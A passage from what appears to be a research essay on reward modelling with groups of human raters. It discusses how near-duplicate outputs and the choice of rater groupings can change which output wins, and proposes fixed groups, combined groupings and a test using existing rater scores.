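Repetition can have a similar effect. Procaccia and colleagues show that adding a near-copy of one output can change which output a standard reward model ranks highest. In their example, three types of people choose among outputs a, b and c. The win rates for a add up to 1.59, against 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c, so a ranks first. Adding an exact copy of c puts b first, with 2.14 against 2.04 for a, because b beats c in 64% of choices and a beats c in only 45%. Systems often write many similar outputs as training narrows their range. If most of the papers on a panel's reading list are variations on one idea, disagreements about that idea will dominate the clustering too.

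The best reply is to update the reward models without updating the groups. A developer can form the groups before training starts, using ratings of a common set of papers written by people, and then keep the membership fixed. It can still update each group's reward model using scores for the system's latest outputs. Procaccia and colleagues' remedy, which gives less weight to outputs that closely resemble others, could help if the developer also uses it when choosing papers for the common set.

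Fixed groups may miss a new disagreement. For example, a system might propose an untried kind of experiment, and raters might divide over it in a way that doesn't match the old schools. The developer could check periodically whether the original groups still predict scores on new outputs better than shuffled groups do. If they don't, the developer could commission new human-written papers on the disputed topic and use those to regroup the raters.

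None of the training experiments above refitted its groups while the system was learning, so the size of the problem is unknown. Polis is the closest working example, since the people it sorts also write much of what they vote on. In the median conversation in Gelauff's collection, the organisers had written only 17.6% of the final statements before voting began. But Polis participants aren't being trained to raise their statements' scores.

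### Choosing the number of groups, and so the winner

The other objection is that whoever chooses the number of groups also decides which output wins. When each group has equal weight, any of the three outputs could win on the panel of eight. An analyst who prefers experimental work could find a respectable statistical reason for the grouping that favours it, perhaps without noticing their own bias.

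Averaging everyone isn't neutral either, because it treats all raters as one group and leaves the weights to whoever recruited the panel. But a plain average has fewer settings that the developer can adjust after seeing the scores. With group-based rules, the developer can limit this freedom by fixing the procedure beforehand, for instance by committing to a minimum group size and to the number of groups that best predicts withheld scores. The choice then can't depend on which output it favours, although the procedure may still pick the wrong number of groups.

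The developer can also calculate rewards under every plausible grouping and combine them. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.6 to the two-school grouping and 0.4 to the one that splits the experimentalists in half. The combined rewards under equal weight are 5.97 for A, 5.03 for B and 6 for C. C's lead over A is so small that the developer should treat them as tied. B has a lower reward than C under both groupings, so the developer can be more confident about ranking it below C.

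Switching to the worst-off-group rule would remove some of the sensitivity, since splitting up like-minded raters doesn't change its result. But the rule gives the smallest groups more power, and an analyst could still block an output by putting its harshest critic in a separate group. Polis's formula partly remedies this, because a group of ten that unanimously rejects a statement multiplies the statement's score by 1/12, while a lone dissenter in a separate group multiplies it by only 1/3.

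With a rule based on a continuous scale, like the one in Community Notes, the developer would not have to choose a number of groups. They would still have to choose how many dimensions the scale has and how strongly to penalise large values, but small changes in a rater's position would cause only small changes in reward. With groups, moving the ninth rater from one to the other changed A's reward by almost a full point.

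No published experiment appears to have varied how alignment raters are grouped and measured what a system then learned. Ye and Benton's system learned from a single simulated expert, and the MaxMin-RLHF and SharedRep-RLHF experiments used simulated tastes in film reviews, chat answers and mathematics. A first test could use the individual scores from Baig and colleagues' study, without training a system. An analyst could count how often a prompt's winning proposal changes depending on whether scores are averaged across all raters, by declared label or by inferred group. With four scores per proposal, most group means would come from only one or two people, so the analyst should compare this count with the count for random groups of the same sizes. If the real groups changed the winner more often, it would be worth training a separate system on each set of rewards and asking new raters from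 every school to judge the results.
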